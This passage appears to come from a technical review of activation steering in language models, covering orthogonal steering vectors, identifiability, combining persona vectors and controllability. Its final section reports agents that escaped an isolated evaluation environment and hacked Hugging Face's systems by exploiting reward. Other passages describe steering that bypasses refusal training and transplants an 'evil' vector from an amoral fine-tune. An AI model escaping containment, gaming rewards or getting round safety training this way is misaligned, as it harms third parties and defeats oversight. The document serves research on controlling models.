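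If steering works by moving activations between basins, the best strength should depend on where each activation starts. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a difference-in-means vector. They either used one strength throughout or chose a strength for each token that would take it to the bottom of the next basin. These are the percentages of tokens for which the model's most likely continuation was Chinese:

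| Strength of steering | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original length of the vector | 59 | 59 |
| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68 | 75 |
| Chosen for each token by its basin | 69 | 78 |
| Best possible for each token | 79 | 82 |

Tuning a single coefficient brought most of the improvement, and the basins added 1 to 3 points. The direction stayed the same in every case, and only the coefficient changed.

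### Features told apart by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found features that share their directions and differ only in scale. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks process one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, so that vector must hold the whole sequence at once.

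Decimal notation works in a similar way. The number 3.7 stores a 3 and a 7 on one line, with the second digit at a tenth of the scale of the first. Lowering the second digit by 2 subtracts 0.2, while lowering the first by 2 subtracts 2. Both digits share the line's only direction, so removing that direction would erase both.

To find out which scheme the networks use, Csordás and colleagues edited tokens in the memory vector and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They tried three kinds of edit: replacing a separate subspace for each position, replacing a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and swapping the vector for one token with that for another at a scale that depends on the position. The percentages of successful edits were as follows:

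| Entries in the memory vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The two smallest networks learned the task, repeating at least 95% of sequences correctly, but only the scaled edits worked on them. Larger networks had room for separate subspaces and used them. This suggests that networks use magnitude coding when they lack room for separate subspaces. Magnitude coding may be less useful in transformers, because normalisation removes an activation's overall length. But normalisation preserves the relative sizes of an activation's parts, so such codes are still possible.

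### Nonlinear features and the number of controls

A nonlinear feature can span several dimensions and still need only one control. Claude represents character count along a curve that takes up six dimensions, but one number determines the position on the curve. Ten behaviours with separate curves of this kind would span 60 dimensions and need only ten controls. The number of dimensions can also underestimate the number of controls. The smallest recurrent networks store as many as nine tokens in the same directions, and an operator can change each token separately.

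Some nonlinear features need more than one control. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama long sequences of words that traced random steps on a five-by-five grid, with one word per square. The model's activations came to form a curved surface matching the grid. Moving along the surface in one direction changed the row but barely changed the column, so two coordinates controlled the position. The number of coordinates matched the number of ways the position could vary, regardless of how many dimensions the surface curved through.

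Linear features can also require many controls, since behaviours with perpendicular directions need one coefficient each. Curvature changes the kind of control. A steering vector with a fixed coefficient is the same for every input, whereas an edit that moves an activation along a curve depends on the activation's current position and the curve's shape. An operator can still treat an angle or a position on a curve as a single control, but must measure the activation before computing the edit.

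### Whether harmful dispositions are curved

Lee and colleagues list deception, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and truthfulness as linear in their table of published findings. The nonlinear entries include weekdays, months, numbers, chemical elements and token position, but no safety-relevant dispositions.

The absence of such entries is weak evidence, because the usual methods would find a direction even if a disposition were curved. A difference in means, for example, always yields a single vector. Gurnee and colleagues trained a linear probe that explained 98.5% of the variance in character count, although the model represents the counts along a twisting curve.

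Reviewers also classify the same finding differently. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a deception feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Lee and colleagues count as linear. Modell and colleagues cite the same study but list deception as an example of structure that extends over several directions. Neither group reports testing whether deception is irreducible.

Refusal cones describe which vectors change behaviour, not how activations are distributed, so they do not settle the question. Persona components could be reducible, for example if warmth and competence vary independently. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few interpretable multidimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some of the candidates, or most such features may need more than two dimensions, which their tests could not handle.

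Modell and colleagues argue that a feature's representation has the same topology as the concept, so that a cyclic concept forms a loop and a scale with two ends forms a curve with two ends. Sycophancy runs from less to more, so their theory suggests a curve with two ends. That curve could still bend, as the curve for ages does, and a fixed vector might then work well at the extremes and poorly in between. One could test this by averaging activations at graded levels of sycophancy, from blunt disagreement to flattery, and comparing steering along a curve through the averages with steering along the straight line between its ends.

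## Hundreds of orthogonal vectors with the same effect

Several directions may control the same behaviour equally well, as the different refusal directions do. The most extreme example so far comes from *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024), which reports hundreds of mutually perpendicular (orthogonal) steering vectors that make a small model answer questions with computer code. If each were a separate control, this one behaviour would take up more than a third of the model's 2,048 dimensions.

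### Finding the vectors

Jacob G-W worked with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and took the first vector from MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that needs no labelled examples of a behaviour. MELBO adds a vector of fixed length to the residual stream at layer 8 and adjusts its direction to change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. This objective does not involve code, and a person names the behaviour afterwards by reading what the steered model writes. One vector of length 7 made the model answer a question about building a bomb by defining a Python class called Bomb.

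The search for further vectors had a different objective. Call the first vector θ₀, and let z(θ) be the layer-16 activation, averaged over the prompt's tokens, when θ is added at layer 8. For each new vector, gradient descent minimises the distance

|z(θ) − z(θ₀)|

After every step, the algorithm subtracts from θ its components along θ₀ and all the vectors found so far. Each new vector must therefore produce the same state at layer 16 while being orthogonal to the earlier ones at layer 8.

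The search produced 1,558 vectors before new ones shrank towards zero, but not all of them worked. Up to about the 700th, the model's next-token probabilities on the bomb question were almost the same as with θ₀. Most vectors up to the late 800s still made the model write code, usually in Python and occasionally in another language such as JavaScript. From about the 1,030th on, most made it either refuse or answer outright without code, and from about the 1,300th most made it refuse. The count of 800 is based largely on Jacob G-W's reading of the answers to one question, although the effect also appeared on other prompts. Searches that started from vectors for writing like an alien species and for posing science problems also gave around 800 each. Since the three behaviours have little in common, the number may depend more on the network between layers 8 and 16 than on writing code.

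The later vectors were also longer than the first, at about 20 instead of 7. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model refused the bomb question as usual. The search did not penalise length, so shorter vectors with the same effect might exist.

### How much 800 vectors can overlap with one direction

One explanation proposed in the discussion of the post was that layer 8 has a single effective direction g, and that each vector has its effect through a small component along g. Perpendicular vectors can each have a component along the same direction. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a plane are perpendicular, but both have a component of 0.71 along (1, 0).

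There is a limit to how many vectors can do this. Let e₁ to eₙ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let g be a unit vector too. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of g along the n vectors cannot add up to more than the squared length of g:

(e₁ᵀg)² + (e₂ᵀg)² + … + (eₙᵀg)² ≤ 1

If every component is at least d, the left side is at least nd², and so

n ≤ 1/d²

At most 11 perpendicular vectors can each have an overlap of 0.3 with g. Among 800 perpendicular vectors, the one with the smallest overlap can have an overlap of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. At a length of 20, that vector pushes the activation at most about 0.7 along g. The first vector, with a length of 7, would need an overlap of 0.1 to give the same push.

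Image classifiers offer an earlier parallel. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved the same bound and showed that a suitable set of vectors reaches it. They used such sets to find small changes to images of handwritten digits that make a network misread them. They found an average of 44 perpendicular changes per image that worked, 25 of which also fooled a second network. They built these changes to overlap with one direction, so many perpendicular vectors can have the same effect even if only one direction is effective.

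It is less clear whether a push of 0.7 along g could make the Qwen model write code. A random unit vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√2,048, or 0.022, along any given direction. About one in 18 would have a component of at least 0.035 along g, which gives a push of at least 0.7 when the vector is scaled to length 20. If that push were enough regardless of the rest of the vector, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code. Jacob G-W did not report this test, which would take little compute. Random vectors as long as MELBO's learned ones usually do no more than rephrase the model's answer, which counts somewhat against the idea that the push alone is enough.

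The explanation also requires the rest of each vector to have almost no effect. With an overlap of 0.035, more than 99.8% of a vector's squared length lies outside g. Later layers would have to be sensitive to a change of length 0.7 along g but almost insensitive to changes of length 20 in hundreds of other dimensions.

### What happens when the vectors are averaged

Jacob G-W also steered with the average of the first 20 vectors found by the search, and the model refused the bomb question instead of writing code. A reader pointed out that averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so the average of these 20 was only about 4.5 long. Jacob G-W then multiplied averages by √n to restore the original length, and the model wrote code again.

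The average of the vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves, but it keeps their component along g, because its component along g is the average of theirs. If only that component mattered, the plain average would have worked. Its failure is evidence against any account in which layers 9 to 16 act linearly, because a linear map that sends 20 vectors to the same output also sends their average to that output.

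An effect that grew with the square of a vector's length would fit better. The table compares the two accounts, with each predicted effect given relative to that of a single vector of length 20:

| Vector added | Length | If only the push along g matters | If the effect grows with squared length | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector from the search | 20 | 1 | 1 | Code |
| The same vector, shortened | 7 | 0.35 | 0.12 | Refusal |
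| Average of 20 vectors | 4.5 | 1 | 0.05 | Refusal |
| Average of n vectors, times √n | 20 | √n | 1 | Code |

The squared-length account could hold only for vectors in some large special subspace, since otherwise any random vector of length 20 would work. Under this account, reversing a vector's sign should make no difference. If the vectors instead work by pushing along g, reversing them should make code less likely. Steering with the negatives of the 800 vectors would therefore help decide between the accounts.

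### Different at layer 8, alike at layer 16

Another reader suggested that the layers in between map perpendicular inputs to nearly the same output, and tested this by rerunning the published code. With the prompt "How do I feed the cat?", the reader added different code-writing vectors at layer 8 and compared the resulting activations at layer 16. These activations had high cosine similarities, except for those produced by vectors from late in the search. Random steering vectors produced activations with low similarities.

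The search forced the layer-16 activations to match on the bomb question, so the match on the cat question, which the search never used, is more informative. Two of MELBO's own vectors also had similar effects, though nothing forced them to match. The vectors were perpendicular and both stopped a model from refusing, and the shifts they caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.52 with each other over all tokens and 0.87 at the tokens that end the prompt. The effects of the two misalignment vectors, which had a cosine of 0.04, also grew more alike in later layers.

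This explanation is compatible with a single effective direction, but only in a later layer. Many different pushes at layer 8 could lead to one direction for code at layer 16. The number of directions that control a behaviour may therefore depend on the layer.

Jacob G-W considered two further possibilities. The first is that the model might store several copies of common features, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with its other features. But code, being more common, should then have many more vectors than alien speech, and it does not seem to. The second is that the vectors might be adversarial, exploiting states the model never enters by itself. Their unusual length supports this, but they also work on different prompts, which makes it less likely that they merely exploit a quirk of one input.

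### Why one effective direction is nearly guaranteed

Suppose that a behaviour is measured by a single number m, such as the log-probability that an answer begins with code. For a fixed prompt, m depends on the activation h at the chosen layer. If this dependence is smooth, then for a small vector v

m(h + v) ≈ m(h) + ∇m(h)ᵀv

where the gradient ∇m(h) lists how fast m changes with each entry of h. Only the component of v along the gradient changes m. Every perpendicular direction has no effect, to a first approximation. So unless the gradient is zero, there is exactly one effective direction for small changes, whatever m measures. The probability that the next word is "Tuesday" has one as well.

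The approximation can fail for large changes. For example, if a stream has two entries, a and b, and m = 3a + 4b + ab, then the gradient at the origin is (3, 4) and the effective direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.1 in that direction raises m by about 0.505, while a step of 0.1 in the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) lowers m by only about 0.005. With steps of 10, the first raises m by 98 and the second lowers it by 48. The averaging results suggest that vectors of length 20 are well outside the range where the approximation holds.

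The gradient can still be a good guide to which directions to try. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* describes Power Steering, a method that picks its vectors from the Jacobian, the matrix of first-order effects between two layers. Its vectors performed nearly as well as MELBO's when scored on the model's next-token preferences, and slightly worse when scored on generated text.

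This argument makes it less surprising to find that one direction controls a behaviour. For one prompt and a small push, such a direction exists for mathematical reasons, so finding it is not evidence of how the model is organised. The argument also implies that the number of directions depends on the number of measurements. A researcher who scores only whether the model refuses gets one gradient. Scoring the reason for refusal as well adds a second gradient, which may point in a different direction.

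Much of the evidence on refusal still holds, because Arditi and colleagues showed more than the existence of a gradient guarantees. Their direction worked on prompts they had not used to find it. An average score over 100 prompts also has a gradient, but if the prompts' own gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the average gradient is a tenth as long as each one. A fixed vector that works strongly on nearly every prompt therefore shows that the prompts have something in common. The direction also worked at full steering strength, and removing the activations' existing component along it stopped refusals. A gradient gives the effect of a push along a direction, but does not show whether the model's ordinary activations vary along it.

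Prompts that share a direction may still need different steering strengths. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares test samples by their difference vectors and by the strength at which a target concept first appears in the output. Samples with similar difference vectors did not need more similar strengths (the correlation was −0.03).

The gradient argument also doesn't imply that a few directions can account for all behaviours. Each measure of behaviour has its own gradient, and the mathematics doesn't require the gradients for flattery, deception and code to lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If experiments showed that they did, that would be a discovery about the model.

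### Steering vectors that behaviour cannot tell apart

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turned the idea of interchangeable vectors into a theorem. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, has the same effect on the output for every prompt and strength. Let J be the Jacobian from the activation to the logits. To a first approximation, adding αv changes the logits by αJv. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

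J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

The theorem assumes that the network is smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of the trait to give distinguishable activations, and that J is not zero. These assumptions do not ensure that a suitable v₀ exists. A model has far more logits than residual-stream entries, so every direction could have at least a small effect on the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath address this gap by noting that J often has a low effective rank, but that still allows every direction to have a small effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ must have no effect on any of them. The theorem is therefore best read as the claim that many vectors are nearly equivalent if some directions have almost no effect through the later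 layers on any prompt.

To estimate how many such directions there are, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the dimensions with noticeable variance. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. But 200 activations span at most 199 dimensions after centring, so if they used one activation per prompt, most of the space had to show no variance. A direction along which activations rarely vary could also still affect the output strongly if someone pushed the activations along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between a direction's variance and its effect on the output.

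Their behavioural tests covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in the same two models. For each trait they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random perpendicular unit vector to v. Classifiers scored the answers to 100 new prompts. The addition changed the scores by an average Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.11 for two independent sets of 100 answers, so the addition had no detectable effect on the traits in this test.

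However, the combined vector still contains all of v. If v has a length of 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector turns it by less than 6 degrees. Jacob G-W's vectors are a more demanding case, since each works without any component along the first. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but the difference in their effects stayed below 0.27. Quite different vectors may therefore be equivalent, but the difference would also be small if neither vector changed the scores much. Some other results fit equivalence poorly. In a test across several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar kind. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance, although Cohen's d already divides by the standard deviation.

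The added directions substantially changed the logits. When the random perpendicular vector was as long as v, adding it to v changed Qwen's logits by 85% to 105% as much as v itself had, and Llama's by 54% to 84%. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different ratio, which divides this change by the distance between the logits under v and under an unrelated random vector of the same length. It was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, which they take as evidence of equivalence. But a network that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long. The Qwen result can therefore be explained without assuming that the model ignores any directions.

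The tests suggest that vectors with the same effect on one trait can differ in their effects on the rest of the output. The gradient argument predicts this, since a direction perpendicular to the gradient for politeness can still change many other features of the output. The argument also supports Venkatesh and Kurapath's main warning, that successful steering does not show that a vector represents the concept it controls. An operator choosing among vectors that control the same trait would need to compare their side effects.

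### States that no prompt produces

A steering vector may also work by putting the model into a state that it would never enter without steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt can produce the same activations as steering does.

The proof relies on a model's context window allowing only finitely many prompts. Their activations are a finite set of points in a continuous space, so a shifted activation is very unlikely to land exactly on one of them. Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's natural activation as a function of the model's weights. For common designs this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, so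 it is enough to find one choice of weights that makes the distance nonzero. They do this for difference-in-means vectors under mild conditions on the prompts. They also show that a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token will miss at the next.

The theorem covers only exact matches. Shifting an activation by a millionth would normally move it off the set of natural points too, without visibly changing behaviour. The theorem also does not account for the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, so experiments are needed to measure how far steering departs from natural states.

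Mishra and colleagues ran their tests on three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using a refusal vector and an "evil" persona vector on ten prompts each. They used SipIt, an existing algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The closest available tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced an ordinary unsteered answer. SipIt searches only prompts of the same length, so they also placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the real one. With 32 or more examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a long prefix changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. Comparing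 only the components along the refusal direction would show whether the examples and the vector act through the same direction.

The difference matters when researchers use steering to judge how vulnerable a model is. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with an attack that forces the answer to begin with "Here". On Llama 3 8B, the "Here" attack succeeded on 93% of harmful requests and steering on 99%. On a version trained to withstand harmful changes to its activations, the "Here" attack never succeeded, but steering still worked on 91%. Anyone who can edit the activations could exploit that weakness, but a user who can only type prompts might not be able to.

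Jacob G-W suggested having the model write code many times without steering and checking whether its activations have large components along any of the 800 code-writing vectors. Vectors with large components would be candidates for directions that the model itself uses, and the rest would more likely be ways of forcing the behaviour from outside.

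## Whether a small set of steering directions could cover a model's failures

Vectors that steer the same behaviour can have different side effects, so a successful steering experiment is only a first step towards a usable control. For a small set of directions to cover a model's failures, four conditions would have to hold:

- Some setting of the controls reduces each important failure. A vector that makes a model lie more may not be able to make it lie less.
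- The failures share controls. Fifty vectors for fifty failures would only confirm that each failure has its own direction.
- Reducing one failure does not cause another or make the model less capable, even when an operator applies several corrections at once.
- The controls work on inputs that nobody used to find them, including long tasks and unfamiliar requests.

None of the experiments below tests all four conditions together, but several of them test one or two.

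### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, extracted a difference-in-means vector for each of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour they combined five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it with 20 questions. They took the activations at layer 15 and added the resulting vector at the same layer, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As a baseline, they simply told the same model in a prompt which character to play. The average scores for the target behaviour were as follows:

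| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

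Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. However, the same model scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted, so it must have known enough to play them, and the vector failed to bring that knowledge out. A vector at another layer might do better, since Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15.

As the steering coefficient grew, the behaviour became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate value and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell from the start. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages probably include strengths well past the peak, so they may overstate how much steering harms answers at its best setting. The ranking of categories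 is also uncertain. Personality traits and misalignment peaked lower than archetypes in the experiments on strength, but ranked above them in the table. Public figures came last in both.

Misalignment was among the easiest behaviours to amplify, and steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting. An attacker could use this, but covering a model's failures requires suppressing them. The scores measure only how well each vector produced its behaviour. Each behaviour also had its own vector, so the results do not show how few vectors could control all 50.

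### What happens when two vectors are combined

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered the conduct of a clinician, general personality and style, primary-school teaching, and work as an agent. They sorted the traits by their scores without steering and by how much steering raised those scores:

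- Natural traits score at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gain at most 10 points.
- Steerable traits start below 70 and gain at least 10 points.
- Intractable traits start below 70 and gain at most 10 points, or give no usable vector at all.

In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable. The gpt-oss counts exclude "evil" because the model refused to write the examples for it. Steering increased hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy the most. Scores for the helpful traits that training had instilled hardly changed, as expected, because they were already near the top of the scale. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the negative direction, so a natural trait might still be easy to reduce.

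They then tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits by adding both vectors at once at layer 20 of Qwen. They called a pair constructive if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score when steered alone. A pair was dominant if one trait survived and the other fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fell by more than 20 points.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
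|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

Steering vectors that work individually may not work together. Only 35 of the 120 pairs of steerable traits (29%) combined cleanly. Pairs of steerable traits matter most for control because a natural trait scores highly even without its vector.

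Geometry may explain some of the failures. Suppose two unit vectors have a cosine of c. Adding both gives a component of 1 + c along each, so if c = −0.6, as might happen with a sombre and a humorous trait, each trait gets only 0.4 of its intended push. An operator could restore the full push by multiplying both vectors by 1/(1 + c), or 2.5, but their sum would then be about 2.2 times as long as either original vector, which makes the inverted U relevant. Even perpendicular vectors have a sum 1.4 times as long as each of them. Zeng and colleagues tested every pair with both vectors at the maximum strength, so some pairs may have failed only because the total push was too large, and they might work at lower strengths.

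The tested pairs also provide little evidence about correcting two faults at once, because both vectors in each pair amplified a trait. Many pairs pushed the model towards two exaggerated styles in the same answer, whereas reducing sycophancy and hallucination together would push it towards compatible behaviours that are mostly normal for it.

If a model suppresses a failure, an operator may still be able to extract a steering direction for it from a less safe related model, provided that one exists. For the "evil" trait in gpt-oss, Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a publicly available version fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original. The original's average evil score reached 61.6, although answers varied widely and the model sometimes returned to its safety policy while reasoning.

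### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still fail on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) first drew attention to this problem by measuring the effect of steering on each example separately. The effect varied greatly, partly because of the dataset rather than the model. Vectors also generalised less well when they pushed a model towards something it does not normally do. This may matter less for correcting an occasional lapse than for creating a new behaviour, but it would be a problem when the failure is the model's normal behaviour.

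*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why steering vectors are unreliable in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering lowered the probability of the intended answer on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would be reliable: how well the two classes of activations separated along the steering direction, and directional agreement, which is the average cosine between the steering vector s and the individual differences Δᵢ that it averages. Differences that disagree partly cancel, which shortens s, and if all the differences have the same length L, the average cosine is |s|/L. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were typically about twice as long as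 the steering vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long, which implies less than 0.25. So even a reliable steering vector typically points about 60 degrees away from the difference for any single example.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

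SNR = |μ⁺ − μ⁻|² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two class averages. Its correlation with steerability, the rate at which the preferred answer changes with steering strength, was 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. After controlling for differences between datasets it was 0.74, so the ratio explained about 55% of the remaining variance. Directional agreement did nearly as well. The intrinsic dimension of the difference vectors, an estimate of how many dimensions they occupy locally, did much worse, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39. Whether a behaviour can be steered therefore seems to depend more on how consistently examples agree than on how many dimensions they spread over.

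These findings conflict with those of Bas and Novak, who found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering success over their 50 behaviours, but the studies used different measures. Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the spread within each class, and parts of their description suggest that they compared scores for the training answers rather than activations. They also measured behaviour in freely written text, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured preference between fixed answers. The signal-to-noise ratio may be a good way to screen vectors for multiple-choice tests but a poor predictor of how well they steer open conversation.

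Researchers also disagree about why some vectors are unreliable. In a simulation where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. This suggests that steering fails when the estimate is poor. Braun argues instead that some behaviours have no single direction that suits every input. Too few examples cannot be the main problem in Braun's experiments, because in most datasets a vector estimated from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one estimated from 500. Changing the kind of training prompt did not help either. Vectors from seven kinds had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86 with each other, but they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. This favours Braun's explanation, although a bias common to all seven kinds of prompt could have the same effect.

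### One actuator and two dimensions

So far, the number of controls has meant the number of coefficients that an operator sets once and leaves alone. If the operator can change them as the model runs, one actuator may reach more than one dimension. Control theory has a standard way to describe this. Let x be the state of a system, u the setting of its single actuator, and x′ the state one step later:

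x′ = Ax + bu, with A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and b = (0, 1)

Written out, the two entries of the state follow

x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u

The actuator sets only the second entry, but the system copies that entry into the first at the next step. To get from (0, 0) to (3, 5), the operator sets u = 3, which gives (0, 3), and then u = 5, which gives (3, 5). The operator can reach any other point in the plane in two steps as well. In general, the states reachable from zero are the span of b, Ab, A²b and so on. Here b = (0, 1) and Ab = (1, 0), which span the whole plane. If A left the state unchanged, Ab would equal b, and the actuator could move the state only along the direction of b.

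Reaching a state is easier than staying there. From (3, 5), the next state is (5, u), whatever the operator does. The state stays the same only if x₁ = x₂ = u, so a single actuator can hold the system only at points on one line. Cycling through several settings does not help, because both entries then have the same average as u over the cycle. This limits the example's relevance to safety, because a model's honesty has to last for a whole conversation. At least in a linear system like this one, the number of actuators still limits how many lasting dispositions can be set independently.

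A transformer can be treated as a system that changes in steps, with either layers or tokens as the steps. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use layers and show that common steering methods act like a proportional controller, which applies a correction in proportion to the current error. These controllers leave a residual error when something keeps disturbing the system. For example, if steering halves the error at each layer and the layer then adds 2, the error settles at 4 (half of 4, plus 2, is 4). Nguyen and colleagues add a term that accumulates past errors, so the correction keeps adjusting until the residual error disappears.

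The comparison with a linear system is much weaker when the steps are tokens. Steering can change which token the model writes, and the model then reads that token as part of its input, so even brief steering may have lasting effects. But there is no fixed matrix A, because the effect of one step depends on the whole text so far. The state also grows with every token, and the output is a choice from a finite vocabulary. Researchers therefore cannot determine what an operator can reach by checking which directions b, Ab and A²b span, and have to estimate it by other means.

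### Measuring what a model can be made to do

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate it by sampling. They call an outcome reachable from a given starting text if some sequence of inputs produces it, and they call a set of outcomes controllable if every starting text can reach all of it. In practice they allow a small margin of error and a small share of exceptions. If there are N distinguishable outcomes, the number of samples m needed for each starting text is

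m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

where δ is the accepted risk of missing an outcome and p is the probability below which an outcome counts as negligible. With ten levels of formality and both δ and p at 0.05, this comes to 104 samples.

The experiments used prompts rather than steering vectors. Three small models had to write stories at a requested level of formality and were told after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples, no model could reach every level within five turns from at least 90% of starting texts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot when corrected. Control generally improved with model size, but without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random answers would miss by 0.33.

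Cheng and colleagues' framework can treat a steering coefficient as an input, so researchers could use it to test a proposed set of controls. Testing eight behaviours jointly, with ten levels each, would require at least 100 million samples, because the formula needs at least as many samples as there are combinations. Classing each behaviour only as acceptable or unacceptable would reduce the number of combinations to 256. If failures rise and fall together, as the dominant factor in EMERGE suggests, many combinations may never occur. The guarantees apply only to the kinds of starting text and input that the researchers sampled, so they would not extend to a deployment where these differ.

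Earlier work on controllability also concerns prompts, and its results do not imply that a few steering directions would be enough to control a model. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) derives a limit on the outputs that a self-attention layer can reach from the singular values of its weight matrices. *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes that this limit loosens in proportion to the number of tokens the prompt writer controls. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) argues that the set of reachable meanings shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

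### Agents that cheat

The behaviours in the two large surveys are mostly ways of answering a single question, but some of the most serious failures reported in 2026 involved agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. In one incident, a swarm of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and attributes the attack largely to misconfigured training environments, which the agents exploited to increase their reward. Zeng and colleagues included nine agent traits, such as "autonomous", "opportunistic" and "ethical", and all nine were natural in both models. But they measured these traits by asking a model how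 it would handle a task, which is a poor guide to what an agent does after hours of failed attempts.

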